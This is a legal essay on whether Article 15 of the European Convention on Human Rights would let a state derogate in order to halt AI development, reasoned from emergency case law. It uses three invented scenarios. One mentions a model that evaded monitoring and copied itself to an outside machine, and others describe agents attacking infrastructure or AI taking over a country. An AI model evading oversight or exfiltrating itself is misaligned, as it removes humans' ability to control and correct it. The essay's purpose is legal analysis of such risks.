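# Derogation under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights in an AI emergency

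## What Article 15 allows and what an AI emergency might be

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty, signed in Rome in 1950, in which European states undertake to secure a list of rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. Its parties are the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. Russia stopped being a party on 16 September 2022, six months after the Council of Europe expelled it (Council of Europe, *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights*, 2022). People who think a state has violated their rights can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Court) once they have tried the national courts. The Court's judgments bind the state concerned. Until the late 1990s the European Commission of Human Rights (the former Commission) examined complaints first, and it wrote some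 of the leading opinions on emergencies.

Article 15 lets a state derogate from the Convention, meaning formally suspend some of its obligations, in a war or a comparably grave emergency. Governments have used it in response to bombings, attempted coups, riots and a pandemic. Some researchers and officials now fear that advanced AI could do damage on a similar scale. AI systems might carry out a large attack, or there might be a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. A government that took such a danger seriously might want to order a halt, requiring companies and others to stop training, running or offering AI systems of a stated kind. It is unclear whether Article 15 would support that order, or whether the government would need Article 15 to issue it. No court has applied the article to AI, and no published legal analysis appears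 to have done so either, so any answer has to be reasoned from cases about other dangers.

### The text

The first of Article 15's three paragraphs lets a state derogate on three conditions. There must be a "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation", the measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, and they must not conflict with the state's other obligations under international law. The European Court of Human Rights' *Ghid privind art. 15 din Convenția europeană a drepturilor omului* (2026) sets out these conditions. It is the Romanian translation of the newest edition of the case-law guide by the Court's staff, who updated it on 31 August 2026. The guide does not bind the judges.

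The Court has never had to decide what counts as a war. It has defined a public emergency, roughly, as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community, and most of the argument about AI depends on that definition. Even after a government has proved an emergency, each measure it takes must separately pass the "strictly required" test.

The condition about other international obligations comes up less often, but it has decided cases. After the 2016 coup attempt, the Turkish authorities arrested a judge of a United Nations criminal tribunal who had diplomatic immunity, and searched his home. In *Aydın Sefa Akay v. Türkiye* (2024) the Court held that Article 15 could not excuse either act. The most important treaty under this condition is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the UN Covenant), because its emergency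 clause is the model for Article 15 and is stricter in places. It requires an official proclamation of the emergency, though the Court has read this requirement generously. In *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993) it accepted a statement by the Home Secretary in the House of Commons. The UN Covenant also forbids any derogation from freedom of thought, conscience and religion. That may be why no state has ever derogated from the Convention's article on religion, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on member States’ practice in relation to derogations from the ECHR* (2023). A halt might also conflict with other treaties, such as those on trade or investment, if it shut out foreign AI companies that the state had promised to admit.

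The second paragraph of Article 15 prohibits any derogation from certain rights. The third requires the state to keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe fully informed of the measures, the reasons for them and the date on which they end. This communication is the notice of derogation. Article 15 does not apply without an official and public notice, a rule the Court repeated in July 2026 in a case that the Rainbow Mission Foundation and others brought against Hungary.

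A derogation is an act under international law, while a state of emergency is a regime that a government declares under domestic law, and either can exist without the other. Between ratifying the Convention and the end of 2022, France declared a state of emergency seven times and a state of health emergency once, but derogated only twice.

### Absolute rights, qualified rights, and liberty and fair trial

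What a derogation adds depends on the right in question.

The prohibitions of torture and inhuman or degrading treatment (Article 3), slavery and servitude (Article 4(1)) and punishment without law (Article 7) are absolute. They cannot be weighed against public safety or suspended in an emergency. In an AI crisis, the police could not mistreat an engineer to obtain a password, and parliament could not retroactively criminalise a training run that was lawful when it was carried out. Article 7 does allow punishment for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law recognised by nations, but that exception would hardly cover a training run.

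The list of non-derogable rights is slightly wider than the list of absolute ones. The right to life (Article 2) is non-derogable, but its text allows killing where force is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence, make a lawful arrest or put down a riot. A derogation in wartime can also exempt deaths that result from lawful acts of war. Protocols added later to the Convention, which bind the states that ratify them, also rule out derogating from the abolition of the death penalty and from the rule against trying a person twice for the same offence.

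The rights to private and family life (Article 8), religion (Article 9), expression (Article 10) and assembly and association (Article 11) are qualified rights, meaning that each article has a limitation clause permitting restrictions for stated aims such as public safety, health or the prevention of crime. The government must show that a restriction has a basis in law, pursues one of those aims and is necessary in a democratic society, which in practice means that it meets a real need and is proportionate to that need. The protocols on property and freedom of movement have their own limitation clauses. The property clause is looser and lets a state control the use of property in the general interest. A government can therefore restrict these rights considerably in a crisis without derogating. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, wrote in 2020,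 "Derogation is not always necessary."

The rights to liberty (Article 5) and a fair trial (Article 6) fall between these two groups, and derogation makes the biggest difference to them. A state can derogate from both, but neither has a general limitation clause. Article 5 gives a closed list of six grounds for detention, including conviction by a court, reasonable suspicion of an offence and pending deportation. Believing that someone is dangerous is not enough by itself. The police must also bring anyone they arrest on suspicion of an offence promptly before a judge. Article 6 requires a fair hearing within a reasonable time before an independent tribunal. A government cannot make a trial less fair to protect public safety, though it might restrict a demonstration for that reason.

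Governments' derogation notices show which Convention rights they think their emergency measures might breach. *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022), a European Court of Human Rights factsheet, recounts that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United Kingdom wanted to detain foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. It derogated because that power might not be consistent with Article 5. Türkiye also derogated after the earthquakes of February 2023, which directly affected about 13.5 million people in ten provinces. The government's *Descriptive Summary of Presidential Decrees Nos. 120 and 121* (2023) explains its first decrees. One lengthened police custody in the disaster area from 24 hours to four days, with up to three more in exceptional cases, and froze judicial time limits. The government said that these measures might involve derogating from Articles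 5 and 6. The other decree allowed mobile pharmacies and restricted nobody, so the government considered that it involved no derogation.

The Court has on occasion read Article 5 to permit more detention without a derogation. In *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), which arose from the war in Iraq, it accepted that a state may intern prisoners of war and dangerous civilians in an international armed conflict, because the Geneva Conventions allow it. Several judges dissented and argued that only a derogation could have made the internment lawful. A government facing an AI emergency in peacetime could not rely on *Hassan*, because the law of war would not apply.

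Limitation clauses already permit a great deal, and the drafters of the UN Covenant disagreed about whether the treaty also needed a derogation clause. El Zeidy (2003), in *The ECHR and States of Emergency*, reports that some thought the limitation clauses sufficient, but the prevailing view was that references to national security and public order would not give adequate legal guidance in a major emergency. The drafters of the Convention then borrowed the clause that became Article 15 from the draft Covenant. The American Convention on Human Rights has a similar clause, while the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has none.

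### The order of the Court's reasoning

When someone complains about a measure that a state took during a derogation, the Court first asks whether the measure was compatible with the right itself, including its limitation clause. It turns to Article 15 only if the measure was incompatible, and then asks whether the derogation was valid and covered the measure. The Court has followed this order since its first judgments on the subject, and the derogation often turns out to be irrelevant. Romania derogated from freedom of movement for its COVID-19 lockdown, but in *Terheş v. Romania* (2021) the applicant complained only that the lockdown had deprived him of his liberty. The Court found that Article 5 did not apply to his situation, so it had no need to consider Article 15. In *Khlebik v. Ukraine* (2017) a derogation was in force, but the Court did not rely on it because neither side had asked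 it to.

Under Article 15, if there was no emergency, the Court need not ask whether the measures were strictly required. Armenia declared a state of emergency in its capital, Yerevan, in 2008 after protests over an election, and derogated. In *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021) the Court held that the government had not shown that the protests threatened the life of the nation, so it did not consider whether the measures were strictly required. The Court can also check whether the state gave proper notice, even when neither party has raised the point.

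A derogation therefore gives a government a second line of defence with few legal drawbacks, because the government need not concede any breach in its notice. States usually write that their measures "may" involve derogating from the Convention. A government that ordered an AI halt could send such a notice and still argue in Strasbourg that the halt was an ordinary, proportionate restriction on property and expression. Without a notice, it would have only that argument. If the Court accepted the argument, it would never decide whether AI had threatened the life of the nation.

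### Who has derogated, and over what

The Council of Europe found that only 17 of the 46 states had ever derogated by the end of 2022, and several others reported that they had never seriously considered it. Six of the 17 (Estonia, Latvia, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia) had derogated only in response to COVID-19.

The number has probably not changed since. The Dutch government's treaty database, the Verdragenbank, lists notices under *Verdrag tot bescherming van de rechten van de mens*, and those dated between November 2023 and May 2026 come only from Ukraine and Moldova. Both are already among the 17, as is Türkiye, which derogated over the 2023 earthquakes. Most of the recent notices are from Ukraine, which sends them as it extends martial law by 90 days at a time.

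| Ground | States and dates |
|---|---|
| Terrorism | United Kingdom (1957–1984, 1988–2001, 2001–2005), Ireland (1957–1962, 1976–1977), Türkiye (1990–2002), France (2015–2017) |
| Armed conflict | Ukraine (notices from 2015 and 2022), Armenia and Azerbaijan (2020), Moldova (from 2022) |
| Coups and insurrections | Türkiye (five times between 1963 and 2018), Greece (1967–1970), Georgia (2007) |
| Violent disorder | Türkiye (three periods between 1961 and 1980), France in New Caledonia (1985), Albania (1997), Armenia (2008) |
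| Infectious disease | Georgia over bird flu (2006), ten states over COVID-19 (from 2020) |
| Energy shortage | Moldova (2021, 2022, 2026) |
| Natural disaster | Türkiye (2023) |

The Convention bodies have found a derogation invalid only three times, though not every derogation has come before them. The Greek derogation of 1967 failed because the military junta could not show a real emergency, and the Armenian one of 2008 failed for the same reason. The Court accepted that the emergency behind the British derogation of 2001 was real, but found the derogation invalid because the detention power applied only to foreigners and discriminated against them without justification.

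None of these derogations was a response to a technology. The closest is Moldova's latest, which began with a 60-day state of emergency from 25 March 2026. In its notice, reproduced by the Verdragenbank, the government cited damage to energy infrastructure and an "imminent insufficiency" of energy. It listed measures it might take, including rationing and orders requiring certain companies to limit the goods and services they supply. A halt would also be an order to companies, issued to prevent something worse. But a notice shows only what a government believed it could do, and a supply failure is far easier to forecast than the behaviour of an AI system that nobody has built yet.

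### Cases A, B and C

The three cases used here to test the law are invented. Each is set in a Convention state with a working parliament and independent courts. They differ in whether the harm has begun and whether the government can give orders to the people who build the AI system.

Case A is an ongoing AI-driven attack. Thieves have stolen a powerful model from a foreign company, and somebody has launched thousands of copies of it as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Over four days the agents have shut down hospital networks, card payments and part of the electricity grid, and several patients have died. Investigators have identified the model and know that about a third of the copies run on rented machines in two data centres in the country. They do not know who launched the attack or whether that person could still stop it. The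 government wants to order every data centre in the country to stop running this model and anything derived from it. It also wants to search premises and customer accounts without a judge's warrant, and to hold suspects for seven days before they see a judge.

Case B is a credible warning about a planned domestic AI system. In six weeks, a company based in the country plans to start training a model far more capable than any it has made before, in its own domestic data centre. During tests, its present model twice evaded monitoring and once copied itself to an outside machine before staff shut it down. The state's AI testing institute estimates a chance of about one in twenty that the next model will cause a loss of control within months of its completion. Two outside groups of experts find the danger real, a third thinks the estimate is far too high, and the company rejects it. Nobody has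 been harmed. The government wants a six-month halt on all training above a stated amount of computing power by any company in the country, with inspectors on site and a ban on publishing the models or the methods behind them.

Case C is continuing risky development abroad. Several companies in a state outside the Council of Europe have spent three years building ever more capable systems, with safeguards that the government's advisers consider inadequate, and they intend to continue. Intelligence reports and the companies' own publications describe near misses but give no reason to expect a disaster in any particular month or year. The effects of a loss of control there would reach the government's own country through its networks within hours. The government has no authority over the foreign companies. It wants to stop them from offering their systems domestically, forbid domestic firms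 to sell them computing power or specialised equipment, and make internet providers block and log traffic to their services. These measures would last until the foreign state accepts controls, which might take many years.

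## What "threatening the life of the nation" means

### The internment of Gerard Lawless

The European Court of Human Rights first interpreted these words in *Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)* (1961), the first case it ever heard. Gerard Lawless, a Dublin labourer, had joined the Irish Republican Army (IRA), an armed group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, but said he had left it and a splinter group by the end of 1956. According to the judgment, armed groups based in the Republic of Ireland attacked police barracks and patrols across the border from December 1956 and raided two explosives stores in the Republic. On the night of 3 July 1957, gunmen ambushed a police patrol in Northern Ireland and killed an officer. This was eight days before the Orange processions of 12 July, when the risk of violence was always high.

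The Irish government then brought into force a 1940 law that let a minister detain anyone who, in the minister's opinion, was endangering public order or the security of the state. Police arrested Lawless on 11 July as he was about to board a ship to England. From 13 July to 11 December the authorities held him in military custody, mostly in a camp with about 120 others, and never charged him or brought him before a judge. They released him when he promised not to engage in illegal activities.

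The Court held that this detention was contrary to Article 5, so Ireland needed its derogation. It defined a public emergency threatening the life of the nation as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency" that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community of which the State is composed". The Court held that Ireland had reasonably inferred such an emergency from a combination of facts: a secret army was using violence from Irish territory, its operations abroad were seriously endangering Ireland's relations with its neighbour, and the attacks had increased alarmingly from the autumn of 1956 through the first half of 1957.

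In *Lawless*, the judges accepted that the Irish government had kept public institutions working "more or less normally" with its ordinary powers. The judgment mentions four deaths in about seven months, all in Northern Ireland. Felix Ermacora, who commented on the decision, thought that emergency measures were illegitimate as long as the organs of the state functioned normally and nothing gravely threatened organised life. El Zeidy reports his view and notes that the majority of both the former Commission and the Court rejected it. Judge Maridakis agreed with the Court's result but wrote his own definition, which included a situation that "might imperil" the normal operation of public policy. After *Lawless*, then, a government has to show a threat to organised life, but not that organised life has broken down.

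In its own report on *Lawless*, the former Commission required a danger to the general public "as distinct from particular groups". The Court did not repeat that phrase, but "the whole population" has much the same meaning. The Commission's distinction is useful for assessing harms that fall heavily on some people and spare others.

### The Greek colonels and the four-part test

On 21 April 1967 army officers seized power in Greece, five weeks before a general election. They suspended much of the constitution, cancelled the election, and told the Council of Europe that internal dangers threatened public order and the security of the state. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought cases against Greece that September.

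The former Commission gave the investigation to a sub-commission, which heard former ministers, police officers and generals, some of them in Athens. Its report, published as the European Commission of Human Rights' *The Greek Case*, turned the *Lawless* definition into a list. A public emergency must have four characteristics:

1. It is actual or imminent.
2. Its effects involve the whole nation.
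3. It threatens the continuance of the organised life of the community.
4. It is exceptional, in that the normal restrictions that the Convention permits for public safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

The word "imminent" came from the French text of *Lawless*, which is the authentic one, and has no equivalent in the English text. The sub-commission also put the burden of proof on the government but left it a margin of appreciation.

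The colonels argued that Greece had faced a Communist seizure of power, a breakdown of public order and a constitutional crisis. The sub-commission found that the country had been tense and unstable since 1965, but it rejected the claim that the Communists were about to take over by force. The arms caches the government described were negligible in size and quality. A supposed Communist plan of action provided for force only if the ruling conservatives put off the election indefinitely, or lost it and refused to hand over power. Because the government had full access to official and secret information, the sub-commission took the weakness of the government's evidence as a sign that no armed takeover was coming.

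The sub-commission examined how well the police had been able to keep public order. Two of the five demonstrations in Athens in April 1967 turned violent, and the worse one left 51 police officers and 17 demonstrators injured. Yet the police had dispersed every demonstration without help from the army, and they cleared an occupied university in Salonica "in a few minutes". When the government banned a large peace march, the organisers called it off, which the sub-commission took as further proof that the government was in effective control. The sub-commission also reviewed 23 strikes and stoppages, of which eight had lasted four hours or less and only two had lasted more than two days. The strikes had not seriously disrupted vital supplies, utilities or services, let alone nationwide.

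These practical measures of organised life apply to an AI emergency better than anything in *Lawless*. A court could ask whether the police and technicians were near the limit of what they could handle, whether people and companies still obeyed official orders, and whether vital services still worked.

The full Commission agreed that Article 15 did not apply. An encyclopedia article, *Greek case*, gives the vote as ten to five and reports that some of the dissenters accepted the government's reasoning about the danger. People who heard the same evidence could thus disagree about whether a country was in mortal danger. In the Council of Europe's *Resolution DH (70) 1 of the Committee of Ministers* (1970), the member governments' representatives sided with the majority, although Greece had by then denounced the Convention. Benedek (2020) suggests that the case could serve as a model for Council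 of Europe bodies today to review more actively whether a state of emergency is justified.

### The refusal over Yerevan

The European Court of Human Rights first refused a derogation by an elected government in *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), half a century after the former Commission refused one by a military dictatorship. The case concerns the protests in Yerevan after the presidential election of February 2008, which the opposition said was rigged. Crowds that sometimes reached tens of thousands had protested peacefully for more than a week when, early on 1 March, the police cleared the main square with unjustified force. Protesters gathered again elsewhere, and fighting broke out in the streets around them. Some demonstrators burned vehicles and threw petrol bombs, and looters broke into shops. Ten people died, eight of them civilians.

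That night the president declared a state of emergency for 20 days and restricted the news media's coverage of domestic affairs to official information. Twice in the following two weeks, security officers at a printing house read the next issue of an opposition newspaper and blocked its printing. The newspaper's publisher, Dareskizb, applied to the European Court of Human Rights.

The Court quoted all four parts of the Greek test. It accepted that the situation had been "undoubtedly very tense" and a serious matter of public order, but held that the government had not shown convincingly, with evidence, that the protests threatened the life of the nation. Most of the crowd had stayed peaceful while small groups fought the police in nearby streets. There was no proof that the protesters had carried firearms or caused any of the deaths. The Court also noted that no Armenian court seemed to have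 reviewed the need for the emergency.

The part Armenia's police played in bringing about the violence also counted against it. A commentator on the blog Strasbourg Observers (2021) treats this as the main reason for the refusal, but the judges said only that the clearing of the square "may have played a role" in the escalation. Even so, a government whose own agencies had released or badly supervised a dangerous AI system should expect questions about its part in the crisis.

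The likelihood of further violence seems to explain why the Court accepted Ireland's derogation in *Lawless* but rejected Armenia's. The number of deaths cannot explain it, because more people died in one day in Yerevan than in the whole Irish campaign that the Court described. Ireland faced an organised and growing armed group that would probably attack again. In Yerevan the disorder ended within hours of the decree, but the restrictions lasted almost three weeks. The Armenian protesters were also exercising a Convention right, which made the Court wary of calling the protests a threat to the nation.

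### Emergencies without violence, in one region or from abroad

An emergency can affect "the whole nation" even if it is confined to part of the territory. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978) the Court held unanimously that an emergency existed in Northern Ireland. It described terrorism there as an acute danger to the territorial integrity of the United Kingdom, the province's institutions and its inhabitants' lives. In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996) it accepted an emergency in south-east Turkey, where the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) was fighting the state. The scholar Thomas Buergenthal, quoted by El Zeidy, argued that an emergency could qualify even if it was confined to one province and did not threaten to spread.

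The two precedents are weaker than they look. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), an earlier English edition of the staff guide, notes that nobody disputed that an emergency existed in the Northern Irish and Turkish cases. It also states that a derogation naming one region does not cover measures the state takes elsewhere. So a government that derogated only for the area around a few data centres could not rely on its notice to justify arrests in the capital.

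The definition does not require violence. El Zeidy points out that the word "emergency" can cover famines, floods and earthquakes, and cites the International Law Association's view that nobody can usefully list the qualifying events in advance. Governments have acted on this reading both during COVID-19 and in other emergencies. In 2006 Georgia derogated over bird flu after declaring a state of emergency in a single district on the Black Sea coast. Moldova derogated in 2021 over a shortage of natural gas, and again over energy in 2022, when people risked being without heat and power in winter, a clear threat to organised life.

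Moldova also provides the clearest example of a danger from abroad. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Moldovan parliament declared a state of emergency, and the government derogated. There was no fighting in Moldova, but the country closed its airspace and large numbers of refugees were crossing its border.

The Court has not ruled on whether the Georgian derogation or any of the Moldovan ones met the test. They are evidence of what governments believe Article 15 allows, and the lack of a legal challenge proves little, since few people have a reason to spend years litigating over a short restriction. But the Court's own cases also support the view that a foreign danger can meet the test. The Court accepted that the British emergency of 2001 was real, though it arose from attacks in the United States and al-Qaeda had not yet attacked British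 territory. In *Lawless*, most of the violence took place in another state, and the Court found an emergency in Ireland partly because of the harm to relations with that state.

### Serious harm that falls short

As a working test, the Greek findings suggest that an emergency threatens the life of the nation when it harms the things that everybody in a country depends on and few can replace for themselves, such as electricity, payments, hospitals, the food supply and a government that can enforce its decisions. Harm that leaves those things working would not meet this test, even if it were very great in total.

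Large job losses from AI would not normally threaten the life of the nation. They might affect millions of people, but hospitals would stay open and the state would still collect taxes and pay benefits. Governments deal with recessions through ordinary legislation, and no state has ever derogated over unemployment or a financial crisis. Job losses might lead to a qualifying emergency if they came so fast that the state could no longer pay pensions and salaries, but the emergency would then be the failure of those payments.

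AI-assisted fraud harms what the former Commission called "particular groups", even when it has very many victims. But if forged voices and documents became so good that banks could no longer tell real instructions from false ones and stopped processing transfers, the fraud would have caused the payment system to fail.

It is less clear whether a single large cyberattack would meet the threshold. In 2007 attackers disrupted the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers for several weeks, and in 2021 criminals forced the Irish health service to shut down its computer systems. Neither country derogated. This suggests that both governments thought their ordinary powers were enough, though it does not prove that the attacks fell below the threshold. Whether ordinary powers are adequate is the fourth part of the test. The refusal over Yerevan also suggests that one terrible day followed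 by a return to order may not be enough. Lord Hoffmann, a British judge, read the phrase even more narrowly and thought that terrorist violence, however serious, did not threaten the life of the nation.

No judgment sets how long a service outage must last, or how many people it must affect, to threaten the life of the nation. A national payment failure lasting an hour is a nuisance, but one lasting a month would leave many people unable to buy food. A court would start to see a threat to organised life somewhere between the two. It would probably give as much weight to whether the failure was spreading and whether anyone knew how to end it as to how many days it had lasted.

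It is also unclear how the test would treat a loss of control that did no visible damage. Suppose an AI system had copied itself onto thousands of machines around the country and nobody could remove it, but every service went on working. The *Lawless* judges accepted a hidden organisation as part of an emergency, but that organisation had already killed people and declared its aims. An AI system that had harmed nobody would be a weaker case, and the government would have to prove what the system was able and likely to do. Officials might also come to depend on AI systems so heavily that they no longer really made the decisions. Judge Maridakis's definition, which refers to public policy established by the "lawfully expressed will of the citizens", would cover this situation better than the Court's definition. But it appears only in his separate opinion, and a change that elected governments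 had made gradually and by choice would be difficult to call a crisis.

### The elements in Cases A, B and C

Leaving imminence aside, Case A meets the test fairly easily. The failure of card payments affects people everywhere in the country. The power cut is only partial, but that matters less because a regional emergency can qualify. Hospital networks, payments and electricity are the vital services that the Greek sub-commission checked and found intact. A government would have a stronger claim on this point than Ireland had in 1957, when institutions were working more or less normally.

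The remaining question in Case A is whether normal measures are plainly inadequate. The government could probably use ordinary law to order the two data centres to shut down the model, but only about a third of the copies are in the country, and nobody knows who launched them. In *Lawless* the Court accepted that ordinary and even special criminal courts could not cope, because it was hard to gather evidence against the IRA, a secretive group that people feared and that operated mainly across the border. The police would face much the same problem with an unknown attacker using machines in several countries. The government's claim would weaken quickly, however, if engineers found a way to block the agents everywhere within a day.

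In Case B the feared harm is national, since a system that escaped its developers would not stay near their data centre. The threat to organised life is harder to establish. The testing institute estimates a one-in-twenty chance of a loss of control, and the chance that this would make power, payments or government fail must be lower unless every loss of control would do so. Besides that estimate, the government would need experts to explain how an escaped system could cause such failures and how likely that was. The company's test records would help, because the two evasions of monitoring and one escape to an outside machine are documented, unlike the Communist uprising that the colonels could not substantiate. But the records cover the present model's behaviour in tests, and a lawyer for the company would argue that they do not show what the next model would do to a country.

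The government in Case B could take another argument from *Lawless*, where the Court counted the danger to Ireland's foreign relations as part of the emergency, though only together with the violence. A loss of control at a domestic company might do as much damage abroad as at home, and other states might hold the host country responsible for allowing it.

The fourth element creates a problem in Case B. If the limitation clauses permit the halt, the inspections and the ban on publishing, normal measures are adequate and, on a strict reading, no emergency justifies a derogation. This would rarely matter in court because of the order in which the judges reason, and in *Dareskizb* they recited the fourth element without applying it separately. The problem matters more to a government deciding whether to send a notice, because it would have to tell the Council of Europe that normal restrictions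 were plainly inadequate while preparing to argue in Strasbourg that the halt was a normal restriction. The cautious "may" in derogation notices only partly resolves this.

In Case C, as in Case B, the foreign origin of the danger should not be an obstacle, given the British and Moldovan examples, and the effects would reach the whole country. The government would again have to show how a loss of control abroad would damage organised life at home, but with less evidence, because it cannot inspect the companies or run its own tests on their unreleased systems. The former Commission was severe with Greece partly because the colonels had every relevant file. It is unclear whether judges would be more lenient with a government that had no access to the decisive evidence.

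Case C has most trouble with the requirement that the crisis be exceptional. The development has gone on for three years without a disaster and may continue for many more. The Court has accepted emergencies that lasted decades, but those involved continuing attacks. A permanent background danger looks more like a condition that a state has to manage by ordinary legislation. States already restrict foreign services and ban sensitive exports without derogating, so it is hard to argue that normal measures are plainly inadequate here. The government's argument would be strongest if the facts changed, for example if there were a near miss much worse than the earlier ones, or reliable intelligence that the companies had dropped a safeguard.

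## Whether a disaster that has not happened can be an emergency

Case A is an actual emergency, because the agents are already shutting down hospital networks and payments. Nothing on that scale has happened in Case B or Case C, so a government would have to argue that the emergency is imminent. Article 15 does not contain the word "imminent", but judges have required imminence for any derogation made before the harm begins. They discussed it most fully in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), which concerned attacks that the British government feared but that had not yet happened in Britain.

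### Detention without trial after 11 September 2001

After al-Qaeda killed several thousand people in the United States, the British government concluded that its close alliance with the Americans made Britain a particular target. It believed the danger came mainly, though not only, from foreign nationals in Britain who supported al-Qaeda's network. It did not always have evidence against them usable in a criminal trial, and Article 3 barred it from deporting those who faced torture in their own countries. Article 5 lets a state detain a foreigner while it takes steps to deport him, but not when it has no realistic prospect of doing so.

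The government therefore derogated from Article 5, and sent its notice to Strasbourg on 18 December 2001. Parliament had passed the accompanying bill in a fortnight, and the full House of Commons had only three days to debate its 125 clauses. The act allowed the Home Secretary to certify a foreigner as a suspected international terrorist and hold him without charge for as long as deportation was impossible. A special tribunal heard appeals, partly on evidence that the detainee never saw. Detainees could end their detention by leaving the country, but most had nowhere safe to go.

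The authorities detained 16 people under the act, mostly in high-security prisons. Eleven of them later complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Of these, one left for Morocco and another for France within three months, but four spent more than three years in detention before their release in March 2005.

### Nine judges in London

The special tribunal and the Court of Appeal both accepted that there was an emergency. The case then went to the House of Lords, at that time the country's highest court, which ruled in December 2004. The detainees argued that no attack was imminent, and they could quote ministers in support. In October 2001 the Home Secretary had told MPs that the government had no immediate intelligence of a specific threat to the country, and the government repeated this in March 2002. No other European state had derogated over al-Qaeda, not even Spain after the Madrid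 bombings. The Siracusa Principles, guidelines on the UN Covenant's emergency clause that legal scholars drew up in the 1980s, also supported the detainees' case. Under them, measures may not rest merely on "an apprehension of potential danger".

The Attorney General replied that an atrocity is imminent if a group credibly threatens it, has shown the ability and the will to commit it, and might strike at any time without warning.

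Eight of the nine judges upheld the finding of an emergency. Lord Bingham did so "not without misgiving". He reasoned that if Ireland had faced an emergency in 1957, Britain could hardly be wrong to see one in the much more dangerous situation after 11 September. He also thought that predictions of what people will do are uncertain and open to reasonable disagreement, and that the government would have been irresponsible not to err on the side of safety. He added that a prediction does not become unreasonable just because the event never happens.

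Lord Hope thought the threat of attack was itself a current emergency. An attack would create a second, much graver emergency, which he did not consider imminent. He conceded that terrorists strike without warning, so there might never be a moment when anyone could call an attack imminent.

Lord Hoffmann was the only one of the nine judges to find that there was no emergency, and he decided for the detainees on that ground. He accepted that the plots were real, though he noted that the claims about Iraqi weapons had made people sceptical of intelligence assessments. But he read the "life" of the nation as a metaphor, distinct from the lives of its people. The Spanish Armada had threatened it because Spain would have taken over English institutions, and Nazi Germany had threatened it for a similar reason. Al-Qaeda could kill many people, but it did not threaten "our institutions of government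 or our existence as a civil community". In his view, the real threat to the life of the nation came from laws like this one.

Lord Hoffmann's definition would exclude terrorism more readily than the AI disasters that some researchers fear, although it is usually seen as an obstacle to derogation. If AI systems took over running a country and its people could not regain control, its institutions would be gone even if nobody had died. A government relying on AI risk could therefore probably show the kind of harm he required. It would have much more trouble showing that the harm was likely and near, a question he did not need to consider because he accepted that a terrorist attack was a real prospect.

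Seven of the judges ruled against the government because the detention power did not fit the threat. It applied only to foreigners, although British citizens had also trained in al-Qaeda's camps. It also let a suspected terrorist leave for a country as close as France and continue plotting there. The House of Lords quashed the derogation order but could only declare the act incompatible with the Convention, a declaration that did not oblige the government to release anyone.

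### The judgment in Strasbourg

The detainees then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, where the British government, unusually, argued that its own highest court had been wrong. The Grand Chamber gave judgment in February 2009 and agreed with the majority of the House of Lords that there was a public emergency.

In A. and Others v. the United Kingdom (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities could reasonably fear an imminent attack because "an atrocity might be committed without warning at any time". A state does not have to "wait for disaster to strike" before it takes measures. The Court found it striking that only the United Kingdom had derogated, but held that each government had to make its own assessment. It also rejected the argument that an emergency must be temporary, since the one in Northern Ireland had lasted for years.

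The Court replied briefly that, in earlier cases, it had considered a much broader range of factors than Lord Hoffmann did and had accepted emergencies in which state institutions were not in the kind of danger he described. It did not say that he had misread the ordinary meaning of the words.

The Court also held that judges must assess the threat mainly on the facts known when the state derogated. If a precautionary measure such as a halt on AI training prevents a disaster, the government will have only its original evidence to justify the measure. The rule protects a government whose evidence was good at the time, even if the danger later turns out to have been small.

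Judges may still take later events into account, and here those events helped the government. The Court noted that the bombings and attempted bombings in London in July 2005 had shown that the danger was very real. Those attacks came about 43 months after the British notice and four months after the last of the applicants left detention. The Court evidently did not think an attack had to happen within weeks to be imminent.

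The Court still found that the detention violated the right to liberty of nine of the eleven applicants, because it discriminated unjustifiably between foreigners and citizens who posed the same threat. A halt that applied only to foreign AI companies could be challenged on similar grounds.

### Closeness in time and the last chance to act

A danger can be imminent because the harm is close in time, as when a flood will reach a town tonight. Some people would also call a danger imminent if the harm is far off but the last chance to prevent it is close. For example, a dam may be ten years from bursting, but engineers can repair it only this summer because the reservoir will never be so low again.

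*A. and Others* is relevant to both senses of "imminent". Its definition, that an attack might come at any time, is a loose version of closeness. Nobody knew the date, but nothing further had to happen before al-Qaeda could strike. The Court's remark that states need not wait for disaster is nearer to the idea of a last chance, since acting afterwards does not help the victims. But the Court has never held that a distant danger is imminent merely because the opportunity to prevent it is closing. A government in Case B would probably be the first to need such a ruling. It could cite the same judgment, which says that the purpose of Article 15 is to let states protect their people from future risks.

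Lord Hope's reasoning would let a government argue that living under an unacceptable risk of an AI disaster is already an emergency, without claiming that the disaster is imminent. But he had in mind a threat from people who already had the will and the capability to attack, whereas in Case B the system that the government fears does not exist yet.

### The argument that AI risk is imminent

A government's argument would have five steps, and an opponent could attack each of them.

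1. *A loss of control could destroy the organised life of a country.* Many people accept that this is conceivable, but the government would have to prove it, and the Greek colonels lost because their evidence of a catastrophe was so thin.
2. *The people giving the warning are credible.* Some of them build the systems in question. Even so, in the British case nobody on the bench doubted that terrorists were plotting attacks, and the judges differed only over what those attacks would do to the country. Experts on AI disagree about whether the danger exists at all.
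3. *The disaster could happen at any time, without warning.* This repeats the Court's words about al-Qaeda, which already had trained members and had already committed mass murder. A new AI system needs somebody to build it first, and a large training run takes time and an enormous amount of computing power, so a government has some chance of seeing it coming. The claim is more convincing for models that companies have already trained and use internally, because outsiders know little about them.
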